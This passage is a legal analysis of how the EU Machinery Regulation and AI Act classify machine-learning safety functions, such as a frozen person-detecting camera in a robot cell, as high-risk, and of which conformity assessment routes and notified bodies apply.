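The criteria for Part A lead to a similar result. Under Article 6(7), the Commission must place a category of seriously risky products in Part A rather than Part B if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing a new technology's risks are uncertain. Both conditions fit learned person detection quite well, whether or not the network is frozen. These criteria bind the Commission when it amends the list, so they are only indirect evidence of what the legislature meant by the original entries.

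The legislative history is ambiguous on whether a camera with a frozen model counts as self-evolving. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied the proposal for the regulation, raises two relevant concerns: software updates can change how a machine behaves after sale, and manufacturers may be unable to carry out a full risk assessment of machine-learning applications before sale. The first does not apply to such a camera. The second applies if the problem is that nobody can test every scene the camera might encounter, but not if the problem is that the system will change after sale.

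The procedures that come with Part A are a better argument for the wide reading. One of them, type-examination, relies on a specimen that every unit must match. This works well for a camera whose model is fixed before sale, but a camera that learns in use starts to depart from the specimen once it is switched on. Type-examination would have been an odd procedure to offer if the legislature had been thinking only of products that change after sale.

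The narrow reading would also leave few lawful products for a notified body to examine under points 5 and 6. Annex III already forbids changes that a machine makes to its own settings or rules, including while it learns, where those changes could lead to danger. A safety function that keeps learning could therefore comply only if its manufacturer tightly constrained it. However, legislatures sometimes regulate products before they exist, and recital 12 expressly refers to developments the legislature expects.

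The strongest policy objection to the wide reading is that it covers too much. If an engineer uses machine learning to choose a single pressure threshold at which a machine stops, the wide reading requires a notified body to assess the device, even though anyone can read the threshold and check it. A hard-to-follow hand-written program of a hundred thousand lines that does the same job does not fall under points 5 and 6. Outside assessment costs money, and the legislature estimates that about 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized.

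The narrow reading would also encourage manufacturers to freeze their networks. That is mostly good for safety, since the product in the factory remains the one the manufacturer tested. But the narrow reading would exempt the kind of system people actually sell from points 5 and 6, including a camera whose serious blind spot stays the same for ten years.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, though by less than its supporters suggest, but the wide reading better fits the entries' purpose. A court could reasonably adopt either.

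### What official and industry bodies have said

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation, but it will not be binding. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), held on 11 April 2025, the guide is meant to clarify the law with examples and best practices, and binding interpretation is up to the Court of Justice. The Commission again told the group, which includes member states, industry, trade unions and standardisation bodies, that the guide would be purely supportive on 27 April 2026, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The group wanted cyber-safety and AI to remain its main focus. The minutes of neither meeting contain a position on frozen networks.

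The AI chapter of the Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation is late. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page that the CE-marking software company last updated on 11 November 2026, the expert group endorsed four draft chapters on 5 November, on cybersecurity, seat belts and other restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. A separate subgroup is working on AI-powered safety functions, and as of October its draft did not have full approval even within the editorial group. The Commission still plans to publish the complete guide in the last quarter of 2026, which would leave manufacturers a few weeks at most before the regulation applies on 20 January 2027.

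The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) include two sheets about points 5 and 6, but neither explains which systems count as self-evolving. One covers how much of a machine the notified body must assess, and the other covers the qualifications a body needs. The organisation's horizontal committee approved both sheets on 5 June 2025, and the expert group endorsed them on 7 November 2025.

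Individual bodies have had to decide for themselves what counts. The Danish Technological Institute's undated page *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* says there is no official definition and gives a working one. It covers software that uses machine learning and operates on generalisations derived from data, whether the training takes place before or during use. The page's example is a safety camera that detects people in work zones around robots. The institute's certification arm is a notified body, so it would probably apply Part A to the frozen robot-cell camera.

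Intertek took the same view on 25 September 2025 and expressly included reinforcement-learning systems that the developer freezes after training. But it relies on unnamed "expert interpretations" and cites no provision of the regulation.

Launer and Karrasch gave the narrow reading on 20 May 2026, stating that the regulation's AI entries do not cover a system that has finished training and no longer develops. The Austrian association's slides gave the same reading on 14 June 2026. Writing for VDMA on 23 September 2025, Gorenflos López had left the question open and asked whether the official guides might answer it.

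Financial interest could explain the positions of Intertek, the Danish institute and the Austrian association, since testing companies sell assessments and manufacturers and their lawyers would like fewer of them. This explanation does not fit UNM's guide, whose contributors included manufacturers such as Michelin and Schneider Electric, the French labour ministry, and Ineris, a public institute that is also a notified body.

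By contrast, TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (March 2026) takes the narrow reading, even though five testing companies own the laboratory. The laboratory complained that fully trained systems, the ones that matter most in practice, fall outside the Machinery Regulation's AI rules. It was then arguing against removing product sectors from the direct scope of the AI Act, and a gap in the Machinery Regulation helped its case. The gap concerns only the AI-specific rules, because the regulation's general safety requirements still apply to a machine with a frozen network.

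The Commission could settle part of the dispute without waiting for a court by amending Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. Under Article 6, it can add categories, withdraw them or move them between the annex's two parts by delegated act. It could, for example, list safety functions with frozen networks as a separate category. It would first have to consult stakeholders and assess the risk using accident and other data, which may be scarce. At the April 2025 meeting, the representative of the European standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC said that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems.

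### The frozen camera in practice

If a specialist firm sells the frozen camera separately, the camera falls under point 5 of Part A on the wide reading. On the narrow reading, it falls under point 15 of Part B, which covers devices that detect people, so the firm could do the assessment itself by following suitable harmonised standards.

For now, the firm would need a notified body on either reading, because suitable standards for learned detection hardly exist. UNM judged in 2025 that the software methods in ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related control systems, could not yet be applied to machine-learning algorithms. The Commission told the expert group in April 2025 that a lack of standards does not exempt a Part B product from outside assessment. Once a suitable standard exists, the firm could do without a notified body only on the narrow reading.

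A bolder firm might already try to skip the notified body by arguing that a camera with a frozen neural network is exempt from the special requirements for self-evolving systems, so an existing standard for detection devices covers everything relevant. The weak point is that the general requirements still apply, including the one that errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. A standard written for conventional sensors is unlikely to cover the ways a neural network misses people.

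The two readings differ more if the company that builds the robot cell also develops the camera and supplies it only as part of the cell. On the wide reading, point 6 applies, and a notified body must assess the camera system but not the rest of the cell. (A builder that buys a camera already assessed by a notified body need not have the cell certified again just because it contains the camera.) On the narrow reading, point 6 does not apply, and point 15 of Part B appears to cover only devices sold as products in their own right. The builder could then assess the whole cell itself, even without a harmonised standard for the camera. A notified body would therefore assess the specialist's camera, while an identical one developed by the builder would get no outside assessment.

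Wrongly following the narrow reading is also riskier than wrongly following the wide one. A manufacturer that follows the wide reading unnecessarily loses some time and the notified body's fee. If it follows the narrow reading and a market surveillance authority or court disagrees, it has been selling its camera without a compulsory certificate, however well the camera detects people, and the authority can order a withdrawal. Until the Commission's guide or a judgment gives better grounds for the narrow reading, a cautious manufacturer will treat its frozen camera as self-evolving. That choice also affects its position under the AI Act, where high-risk status depends partly on whether the law requires an outside assessment.

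## When AI in a machine is classified as high-risk

Article 6(1) of the AI Act sets two conditions for classifying AI in a product as high-risk. One is compulsory outside assessment, and the other concerns the AI's role in the product.

### The two conditions

The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the system must be intended for use as a safety component of a product, or be a product in its own right, and the product must be covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Second, that law must require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on the market or into service.

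Whether a machine meets the assessment condition depends on Machinery Annex I. Products outside that list never need a notified body, so AI in them cannot be high-risk under Article 6(1), however much harm it might do.

The role condition has two branches because firms supply AI in different ways. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats an AI system as a product in its own right if a firm markets it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and the product law regulates it directly. The robot-cell camera fits this description when a specialist firm sells it, and its classification then depends on whether the camera itself must undergo outside assessment. If the builder of the cell develops the camera as part of the cell, the camera is a component, and its classification depends on whether the cell must undergo outside assessment. An AI system that meets both conditions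 can be high-risk however it is delivered, including as a software update, an add-on or a remote service.

The AI Act's own definition of "safety component" applies here. The Digital Omnibus on AI added paragraphs 1a and 1b to Article 6, which affect how that definition applies. Paragraph 1a makes recital 7's exclusions binding for AI used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as optimisation and convenience. Paragraph 1b removes the exclusion for any such system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

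Paragraph 1b does not mention property, although the definition in Article 3(14) does. If a wear-prediction tool serves only to prevent production stops, and a missed warning could at worst wreck a spindle in a closed housing, its provider can now argue that paragraph 1a excludes the tool and paragraph 1b does not reverse that exclusion. An authority might answer that "health and safety" in paragraph 1b is shorthand for the longer phrase in the definition, but the provider's argument seems stronger.

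Article 2(2) of the AI Act, which limits which of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in machinery, lists Article 6(1) but not Article 6(1a) or (1b). This omission is probably not significant, because Article 2(2) also leaves out Article 3, which contains the definitions needed to apply Article 6(1).

### Why the test still matters for machinery

Article 6(1) refers to AI Act Annex I as a whole, so its high-risk test still covers machines after the legislature moved them from Section A to Section B. The Machinery Regulation uses the same test instead of defining its own class of risky AI. The new text in its Article 8 directs the Commission to write requirements for AI that is high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(1)" of the AI Act.

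Manufacturers will therefore have to check the AI Act first to find out whether a machine must meet the requirements due by August 2028, although the Machinery Regulation will contain those requirements.

Under this arrangement, when the Commission adds a category to Machinery Annex I or withdraws one, it also changes which AI is high-risk, without amending the AI Act. A Court of Justice judgment on Article 6(1) in a case about toys or lifts could likewise change which machines must meet the new requirements. The Commission can write those requirements only for AI that meets both conditions for high-risk classification.

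### When the manufacturer may assess itself

A manufacturer that follows suitable standards can do its own assessment of a product listed in Part B of Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. Whether the law still "requires" a third-party assessment of such a product is open to dispute.

On a strict reading of Article 6(1) of the AI Act, AI in a machine is not high-risk if the manufacturer can assess the machine itself by following harmonised standards, since nobody obliges it to use a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, accept that the text suggests this but reject the reading because of Article 43(3). That provision lets a manufacturer use standards to avoid outside assessment only if it also follows standards covering the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI. If the option to self-assess took a product's AI out of the high-risk class,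 this rule would never apply. They conclude that anyone classifying the AI must assume the manufacturer has not applied any harmonised standards.

Under the strict reading, firms could also in effect choose their own risk class, which would be odd. Suppose two firms sell the same person-detecting camera and it belongs in Part B. One follows a suitable standard and assesses the camera itself, so its camera would not be high-risk. The other uses its own technical solution and must go to a notified body, so its camera would be high-risk.

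The European Commission objects to this in its draft guidelines. It says that manufacturers may choose a procedure, but not the classification. In its view, classification depends on whether the law governing the product requires closer scrutiny before sale, either by a third party or through "equivalent mechanisms", which include self-assessment with mandatory use of harmonised standards. It therefore treats AI safety components of products in either part of Machinery Annex I as high-risk.

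The phrase "equivalent mechanisms" does not appear in Article 6(1), and this is the weakest step in the Commission's argument. A firm that checks its own work against a standard has not undergone a third-party assessment. The Commission has better support in recital 15 of the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, where the legislature explains that a manufacturer's option to avoid third-party assessment by applying standards should not affect whether AI in a toy is high-risk. The recital presents this as a consequence of the AI Act, not as a special rule for toys. That weakens the objection that the legislature would have written the same into the Machinery Regulation if it had wanted the same result there.

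Under Recital 20 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, classifying the AI in a product as high-risk does not force the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law allows self-assessment on the basis of harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that option, and the amended Article 43(3) contains the same rule. Recital 20 also supports the Commission's position on classification. On the strict reading, hardly any manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI could assess those products themselves, so the legislature would have had little reason to protect that option.

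Both recital 20 and Article 43(3) refer only to products under Section A, and machinery is now in Section B. Applying their logic to machines is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one. The assessment condition covers both sections in a single sentence, and there seems little reason for "required" to mean something different for a press than for a toy. A court would probably side with the Commission, though a manufacturer could use the wording to argue otherwise.

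The Commission's guidelines are not yet final. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July 2026, and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the guidelines, so a firm that departs from them will need well-reasoned documentation.

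High-risk status may still lead some manufacturers to use a notified body. To allow self-assessment, standards must be specific to the kind of product and cover all the relevant requirements, which from August 2028 will include the new ones on AI. The Digital Omnibus on AI lets manufacturers rely on AI Act standards for these requirements in the meantime, but those standards will probably cover AI in general rather than presses or person detectors. Read literally, Article 25(3) of the Machinery Regulation would then still require the manufacturer to use a notified body.

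### Machines that need outside assessment only in part

Point 6 of Annex I, Part A, of the Machinery Regulation lists machinery with built-in learned safety systems, but "in respect only of those systems", so a notified body would examine a robot cell's self-evolving camera but not the rest of the cell. For AI used as a safety component to be high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, the product it protects must be required to undergo third-party assessment. Here that product is the whole cell, and Article 6(1) does not address products that need such assessment only in part.

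A builder could try to use this gap to argue that the camera is not high-risk, because neither branch of the role condition leads to a product that must undergo outside assessment. The notified body assesses the camera, but the camera would not be a product because nobody has placed it on the market independently. The cell is a product, but the notified body does not assess it as a whole.

The structure of the Machinery Regulation weakens the builder's case for avoiding an outside assessment. Point 6 lists the machinery itself, and Article 25(2) requires the manufacturer of listed machinery to apply one of the procedures involving a notified body, whose identification number then follows the CE marking on the machine. The cell therefore seems to need an outside assessment, though one of limited scope.

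The builder's argument would also defeat the purpose of the 2026 amendment. Most robots and forklifts appear in Machinery Annex I only if they contain learned safety functions, so the new requirements would not apply to many of the systems for which the legislature ordered them. Jacobs and colleagues assume the opposite, describing the machine-learning entries as a "regulatory workaround" that makes both learning components and the machines containing them high-risk. However, their quotation from Part A stops before the words that limit the assessment.

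If the cell does count as a product that must undergo outside assessment, the camera could cause other AI in the cell to be classified as high-risk. Suppose the cell also has a learned motion planner, and a planning error could fling a workpiece over the fence. The planner has no safety function, so point 6 does not cover it and the notified body need not examine it. But its failure endangers people, so it is a safety component under the AI Act. If outside assessment of the camera is enough to satisfy the assessment condition for the whole cell, the planner is high-risk too. Replacing the camera with a light curtain would then mean the planner was no longer high-risk, although it would be just as dangerous.

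The most sensible solution is to apply the limit in point 6 to Article 6(1) as well. The cell would then count as needing outside assessment only for the purpose of classifying its learned safety system, so the camera would be high-risk and the planner would not. The new Article 6(1c) gives this some support. It disregards an outside assessment that the law requires solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, so the legislature was evidently willing to consider why a product needs an assessment. But it excluded only one kind of reason when it could have excluded others, and the Commission's draft makes no exception for point 6 when it describes AI safety components of listed products as high-risk. The planner's status will remain doubtful until the Commission or a court addresses it.

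Point 6 is unusual in this respect. The problem does not arise when Machinery Annex I lists a whole machine, as it does many presses, because the entry covers the machine without limit. On the Commission's reading, any AI safety component in such a machine meets the assessment condition, whether or not it has a safety function or evolves.

### Dangerous machines outside the list

The crop sprayer's AI targeting system may be a safety component under the failure test, which would meet the role condition. However, it fails the assessment condition because Machinery Annex I does not list sprayers and the system does not serve a safety function that would bring it under point 6. It is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1), and the requirements due by August 2028 will not apply to it.

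The European Commission defends this structure as proportionate. The AI Act builds on the risk classes in existing product laws and does not change a product's risk profile, which avoids burdening products that those laws treat as low-risk. This works well enough when the AI adds little to a danger that lawmakers have already considered.

This approach works less well when AI changes the danger. On an older sprayer, a driver who could see a person at the edge of the field would stop spraying. If the targeting system makes that decision, the risk depends on a factor that played no part in the decision to leave sprayers off the list. Cases like this prompt the complaint that Article 6(1) misses risks specific to AI. Jacobs and colleagues note that the legislature warned, in recital 64 of the AI Act, that product laws do not deal with such risks. The Machinery Regulation's entries on machine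 learning address the problem, but only for self-evolving safety functions.

The sprayer's manufacturer must still meet the general safety requirements of Machinery Annex III. If those requirements prove inadequate, the Commission can add a category to Machinery Annex I. A member state that thinks a missing category should be on the list must tell the Commission, which must then assess the risk immediately but does not have to change the list.

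### The route through AI Act Annex III

AI in an unlisted machine can also be high-risk because of its use. Article 6(2) of the AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure. This applies even if no safety component or notified body is involved.

Employment is the area most likely to matter for machines. The entry covers AI intended to allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance and behaviour. For example, it covers forklift fleet software that records how fast each driver works and gives urgent jobs to the quickest, even if the software could never cause a collision. Software that only sends the nearest free truck does not allocate tasks based on drivers' behaviour or traits, but it may be high-risk as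 a monitoring tool if it also reports slow drivers to a supervisor.

The critical infrastructure entry covers safety components in, for example, the supply of water, gas or electricity. An AI system that shuts down pumps at a waterworks to prevent a dangerous failure could therefore be high-risk, even though Machinery Annex I does not list pumps.

Article 6(3) exempts AI with a listed use from high-risk classification if it does not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment that a person makes. The provider must document this conclusion before sale and register the system in an EU database. AI that profiles people cannot be exempted, so the exemption will rarely help a provider whose software scores individual drivers.

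On this route, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to the forklift software from 2 December 2027, because Article 2(2) restricts the Act only for AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). The provider assesses the software without a notified body (biometrics is the main exception among the listed uses). The duties take effect eight months before the deadline for the machinery requirements, which the Commission has not yet written.

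A system can be high-risk under both routes. For example, the robot-cell camera would qualify under both if it also timed how long each worker spends loading parts and reported the results to management.

### Five products under both conditions

The table applies Article 6(1) to five products and follows the Commission's view that the option to self-assess does not affect classification. An AI system controls the press's ram, and an error could crush the operator's hand. The AI in the moulding machine only checks finished parts for blemishes. Part B of Machinery Annex I covers both machines because workers load or unload them by hand.

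| Product | Role condition | Assessment condition | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen person-detecting camera, sold separately | Met: the camera has a safety function and is itself a product | Met: Part A or Part B lists it, depending on what "self-evolving" means | Yes |
| The same camera, built into a robot cell by the cell's manufacturer | Met: the camera has a safety function | Met only if a frozen network counts as self-evolving | Disputed |
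| Metal press with AI control of the ram | Met: failure could injure the operator | Met: Part B lists the press | Yes |
| Plastics-moulding machine with AI inspection of finished parts | Not met: no safety function and no danger if the AI fails | Met: Part B lists the machine | No |
| Crop sprayer with AI targeting | Met, in the Commission's view: failure could endanger people nearby | Not met: Machinery Annex I does not list the sprayer | No, although the AI could injure someone |

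## Who checks the machine: conformity assessment and notified bodies

In 2024 the EU legislature planned for one notified body to check a machine and its AI together. Since machinery moved to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I in July 2026, notified bodies assess learned safety functions in machines under the Machinery Regulation alone.

### The joint procedure planned in 2024

Article 43(3) of the AI Act makes the Act's requirements part of the assessment under a Section A product's own law. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the notified body for the robot-cell camera would also have checked matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

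Article 43(3) also applies parts of Annex VII of the AI Act, which give the notified body powers suited to software trained on data. It can ask to see the training, validation and test data. It can require further tests, or run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If all other means of verifying conformity fail, it can inspect the trained model, including its parameters. A provider whose training data do not meet the Act's requirements must retrain the system before applying again.

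A notified body for machinery would not have needed a designation under the AI Act for this work, but the authority that notified it would have had to check that it met four paragraphs of Article 31. Two of them require independence, so the body must have no stake in the provider or its competitors and must not develop, market or advise on high-risk AI. Another requires permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data they use and the Act's requirements. The fourth requires the body to cooperate with other notified bodies and keep up with standards. The staffing rule would have mattered most, because the Machinery Regulation already has similar rules on independence and cooperation.

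For products in Part B of Machinery Annex I, manufacturers could have self-assessed only if they followed the AI Act's standards as well as the machinery ones. If a standard on data quality, for example, had been missing, the manufacturer would have needed a notified body even if it had followed every machinery standard.

The move to Section B may have a lasting effect on what a notified body can demand to see. The Commission must write machinery requirements that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. That list does not include Article 43 or Annex VII. The camera will eventually have to meet much the same requirements, but unless the Commission chooses to add something similar to those provisions, the body checking it will lack an express right to see the training data or the weights.

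The difference may be smaller in practice. The machinery file must describe, where appropriate, the data and validation behind a sensor-based safety system, and a notified body that cannot verify a camera's safety must refuse the certificate. A firm that hid its test images would therefore probably not get one. But the body has to negotiate with the manufacturer, its paying customer, for access that the AI Act would have given it outright.

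### Three routes for the robot-cell camera

If a specialist firm sells the camera and treats it as a Part A product, Article 25(2) of the Machinery Regulation gives the firm three conformity assessment routes. They differ most in what happens when the firm retrains the network.

| | Modules B and C | Module H | Module G |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the notified body checks | The camera's design and at least one specimen | The firm's quality system, plus the file for one model of each product category | The individual unit |
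| What it issues | EU type-examination certificate | Approval of the quality system | Certificate for that unit |
| Expiry | Five years at most | No fixed date, but periodic audits | No fixed date |
| If the firm retrains the network | The body must approve a change that may affect conformity | No approval needed if the quality system stays the same | The body must verify each new unit anyway |

#### Type-examination (modules B and C)

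The firm applies to one notified body and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another. It provides the technical file and access to a specimen, and the body can ask for more specimens if it needs them for testing.

For the parts of the design that follow harmonised standards, which might include the circuit that sends the stop signal, the body then checks that the firm has applied the standards correctly. For the other parts, it must examine and test whether the firm's own solution meets the essential requirements. The neural network is one of these parts for now, so the body has to judge for itself whether the camera detects people well enough.

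If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, which can carry conditions, such as restricting the camera to a certain range of lighting. The body also writes an evaluation report, but apart from its duties to the authorities, it can release the contents only if the manufacturer agrees. A factory that buys the camera may never learn how many people the camera missed in the tests.

A notified body that refuses a certificate must give detailed reasons and offer an appeals procedure. It must also tell the other notified bodies about the refusal, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to find a more lenient one.

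Under module C, the notified body's number appears after the CE marking on every unit, although the body may have examined only one.

The firm must tell the notified body about modifications that may affect conformity, and the body must approve these in an addition to the certificate. New weights can change which people the camera misses, so they almost certainly count as such a modification. A firm that sends out a retrained network twice a year would need approval twice a year. If a camera only adjusts its detection threshold, the body could approve the limits of adjustment as part of the type. The procedure is poorly suited to a camera that keeps learning, because the camera soon differs from the certified specimen.

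Intertek's *When Machines Learn* (2025), by company engineer Paul Yu, raises the question of how to ensure that each version of a robot's model stays compliant when the model is updated regularly. The approval rule answers this question for new cameras. The answer is less clear for cameras already in factories. A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment, but the regulation excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned from that concept. A careful firm would send existing customers only versions its notified body has approved.

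A notified body can also review a certificate even if the camera has not changed. It must follow the state of the art and decide whether advances mean that the approved type may no longer comply. For example, if competing networks missed far fewer people in poor light two years after certification, the body could reopen the file. If it found the certificate no longer valid, the firm would have to stop placing the camera on the market.

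To renew a certificate, the firm must apply between twelve and six months before it expires. A simplified review without new tests is available only if neither the product nor the state of the art has changed. A steel guard is more likely to meet that condition than a neural network, because the state of the art in machine vision is likely to change within five years.

#### Full quality assurance (module H)

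Under module H, the firm submits its quality documentation, which must explain, among other things, how it verifies designs and how it will meet the essential requirements where it does not fully follow standards. For the camera, the documentation would presumably cover how the firm collects and labels images and how well a network must perform before release.

At least one auditor must have experience of assessing the relevant products and technology. The auditors visit the firm and read the technical file for one model of each category, to check whether the firm can identify the requirements and carry out the necessary tests. The procedure does not require them to test the camera themselves. The notified body may also make unannounced visits between its periodic audits and test products.

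Under module H, a firm must report intended changes to its quality system, but not every change to a product. It could therefore release new weights every month without asking the notified body, provided it followed the approved process. This makes the module attractive to firms that retrain often.

It is debatable whether Module H protects workers as well as type-examination does. In a type-examination, an outside body examines the actual network, but only at one point in time, and a firm that needs approval for each version may put off a useful correction. Module H lets the firm release the correction at once, but if the firm's own release test misses a fault, each new version may pass with that fault. Much depends on whether the auditors understand machine learning well enough to notice the gap in the test.

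#### Unit verification (module G)

Module G suits a builder that develops a camera system for a single robot cell. The notified body tests the camera system, but not the rest of the cell. It tests against the relevant standards or, where none exist, decides which tests are appropriate. For person detection based on machine learning, the body largely chooses the tests itself.

The list of documents for this route includes the risk assessment, drawings and test reports. Oddly, it omits the description of data, development and validation that the lists for the other two routes include for sensor-based safety systems. A builder could therefore object to providing one. But the file must still make it possible to assess conformity, and it is hard to see how a body could assess a neural network without that description, so a competent body would ask for it anyway.

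#### When somebody else changes the camera

A factory might retrain the network on images of its own staff. Under Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations, including the assessment procedure. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. If the retraining of a Part A camera counts as a substantial modification, the factory would have to go to a notified body itself.

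The definition is narrow, however. The change must create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that hazard or risk must require either adding guards or protective devices that involve changes to the existing safety control system, or taking extra measures for stability or strength. A retrained network that misses more people plainly increases the risk. But if the factory can fix the problem by reinstalling the old weights, it could argue that nothing had to be added and that it never became a manufacturer.

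Importers and distributors face a stricter rule. They take on the manufacturer's obligations if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, so a dealer that retrained the camera before delivery could hardly make the same argument.

### How Part B differs

If the frozen camera belongs in Part B instead, the firm can also choose module A once suitable standards exist. The firm would prepare the same technical file, but no outsider would have to read it before sale. The firm must keep the file for at least ten years, and the authorities could ask for it later.

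Under module A, there is no certificate to expire, and no notified body approves a retrained network. The firm decides whether the new version still conforms, and no notified body's number follows the CE marking. A buyer can tell from the marking whether a notified body was involved, but not whether the firm avoided one by following standards or by misclassifying its product.

### Who may assess

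A testing organisation becomes a notified body by applying to an authority in its own member state. It names the procedures and kinds of machinery it claims competence in, and usually attaches a certificate from the national accreditation body. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within two weeks, the organisation may start work. If the organisation is not accredited, the authority must send other evidence of its competence, and the period for objections is two months.

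Under Articles 26 to 42 of the Machinery Regulation, a notified body must be independent of the products it assesses and cannot offer consultancy that conflicts with this role. The pay of its managers and assessors must not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. The body must have liability insurance and staff with suitable training and experience for each kind of product in its notification. National authorities can suspend or withdraw a notification, and the Commission must investigate doubts about a body's competence.

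None of these requirements mentions AI, but the general rule on suitable staff implies that a body notified for points 5 and 6 of Part A needs people who understand machine learning.

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, where these bodies agree common guidance, was more specific in June 2025. It said that machinery bodies covering points 5 and 6 had to meet the four paragraphs of Article 31 of the AI Act, but did not need to be notified bodies under that Act. It based this on Article 43(3), which no longer applies to machinery.

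The AI Act no longer gives notified bodies any role in assessing machinery, which further supports the second part of that guidance. The first part has lost its legal basis, but it may keep some practical force because notified bodies must apply their coordination group's documents as general guidance under the Machinery Regulation. An authority wanting to refuse a body for lack of AI expertise would now do better to rely on the general rule on staff.

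#### The AI Act's competence codes

The Digital Omnibus on AI added Annex XIV to the AI Act. The annex lists codes that describe what a body designated under the Act may assess. One group of codes refers to product laws, another to biometric systems, and a third to types of AI technology. The product codes run from AIP 0102 to AIP 0112. There is no AIP 0101 because the same amendment removed machinery, which had been the first product law listed in Section A.

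A body that wants to assess camera-based obstacle detection in lift doors would apply for AIP 0104, the code for lifts, and AIH 0204, the code for AI that processes images and video. No product code exists for a camera that guards a robot cell. A machinery body therefore needs no AI Act designation to assess such a camera, and could not get one specifically for machines.

The technology codes would have been useful for machinery too. A notification under the Machinery Regulation lists the conformity assessment modules and kinds of products a body covers, so it can show that the body covers learned safety components. It need not show whether the body has experience with images, sound or vibration data, although a body that is good at judging one kind of data may be poor at judging another.

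Accreditation documents may not close this gap. INAB, Ireland's national accreditation body, wrote in its *Arrangements for bodies transitioning to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that it did not envisage listing every possible type of machine in a body's scope of accreditation. A manufacturer looking for a body to assess its camera should therefore ask each candidate about its earlier work on learned vision systems.

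#### Bodies for products still in Section A

The joint procedure still applies to lifts, toys, medical devices and the other products in Section A. Under the amendment, bodies already notified under one of these product laws can start assessing high-risk AI without an AI Act designation, provided they have been checked against the same four paragraphs of Article 31. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

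It is unclear whether a notified body can keep assessing high-risk AI after the deadline to apply for designation, while its application is pending. Recital 18 describes the power to assess as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but Article 43(3) gives only a deadline for applying. Under the recital, a body that applied on the last day would have to stop until it was designated, whereas the article's wording would probably let it continue.

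The high-risk duties for these products apply from 2 August 2028, about six months after the deadline. If designations take longer than that, some bodies would be unable to work under the reading in the recital when manufacturers most need them.

The amendment also lets a body seek designation under the AI Act and a product law in a single application, but only if the product law provides for such a procedure. Either way, a body designated under several Section A laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and its AI Act designation counts for all of them.

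Notified bodies for machinery can use neither the transition nor the single application, but they don't need them if they assess only machines. Testing companies that assess both lifts and machines have extra work. They need an AI Act designation for lifts, which has no effect on their machinery work, even if the same engineers test similar cameras in both.

Manufacturers can face a similar split. If an AI system in a Section A product also has one of the high-risk uses in AI Act Annex III, the provider follows only the product's procedure. Machinery has no such rule. If the robot-cell camera also timed workers and reported them to management, its maker might need a notified body for the safety function and a separate internal assessment under the AI Act for the monitoring. The maker could object that Article 2(2) of the AI Act exempts high-risk AI in machinery from nearly the whole Act,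 whatever else the AI does. Read literally, the article would let a firm escape the rules on monitoring workers by adding a safety function, which the legislature can hardly have intended.

### Capacity, cost and certificates

TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, announced in an undated press release that it was the first notified body under the Machinery Regulation to appear in the Commission's database. It offers all three conformity assessment routes for products in Machinery Annex I and lists machine learning among the areas where it supports manufacturers. In April 2025, Machinery Market's *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised by EU as 'Notified Body'* (2025) reported that TÜV Rheinland, another German testing company, had also become a notified body under the regulation.

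A body notified under the regulation may not cover learned safety functions. Annex I also includes chainsaws and vehicle lifts, and a body may be competent only for those. TÜV SÜD's announcement mentions AI-supported safety functions when it describes Annex I, but does not state that its own notification includes points 5 and 6. The Commission must publish the activities for which each body is notified and keep the list up to date, so readers can check a body's scope in the Commission's database.

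Certificates are harder to count because the rules on type-examination do not provide for publishing them. Notified bodies must report them to their national authority, and the Commission, member states and other notified bodies can obtain copies. Outsiders learn of a certificate for a machine-learned safety device mainly when the manufacturer or the notified body announces it, and TÜV SÜD announced none in its press release.

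Yu writes that involving third parties adds complexity, time and cost, but he gives no figures. The regulation sets neither a maximum fee nor a deadline for a first assessment. It only requires notified bodies to consider the interests of small and medium-sized firms when setting fees, and to finish reviewing an existing certificate before it expires.

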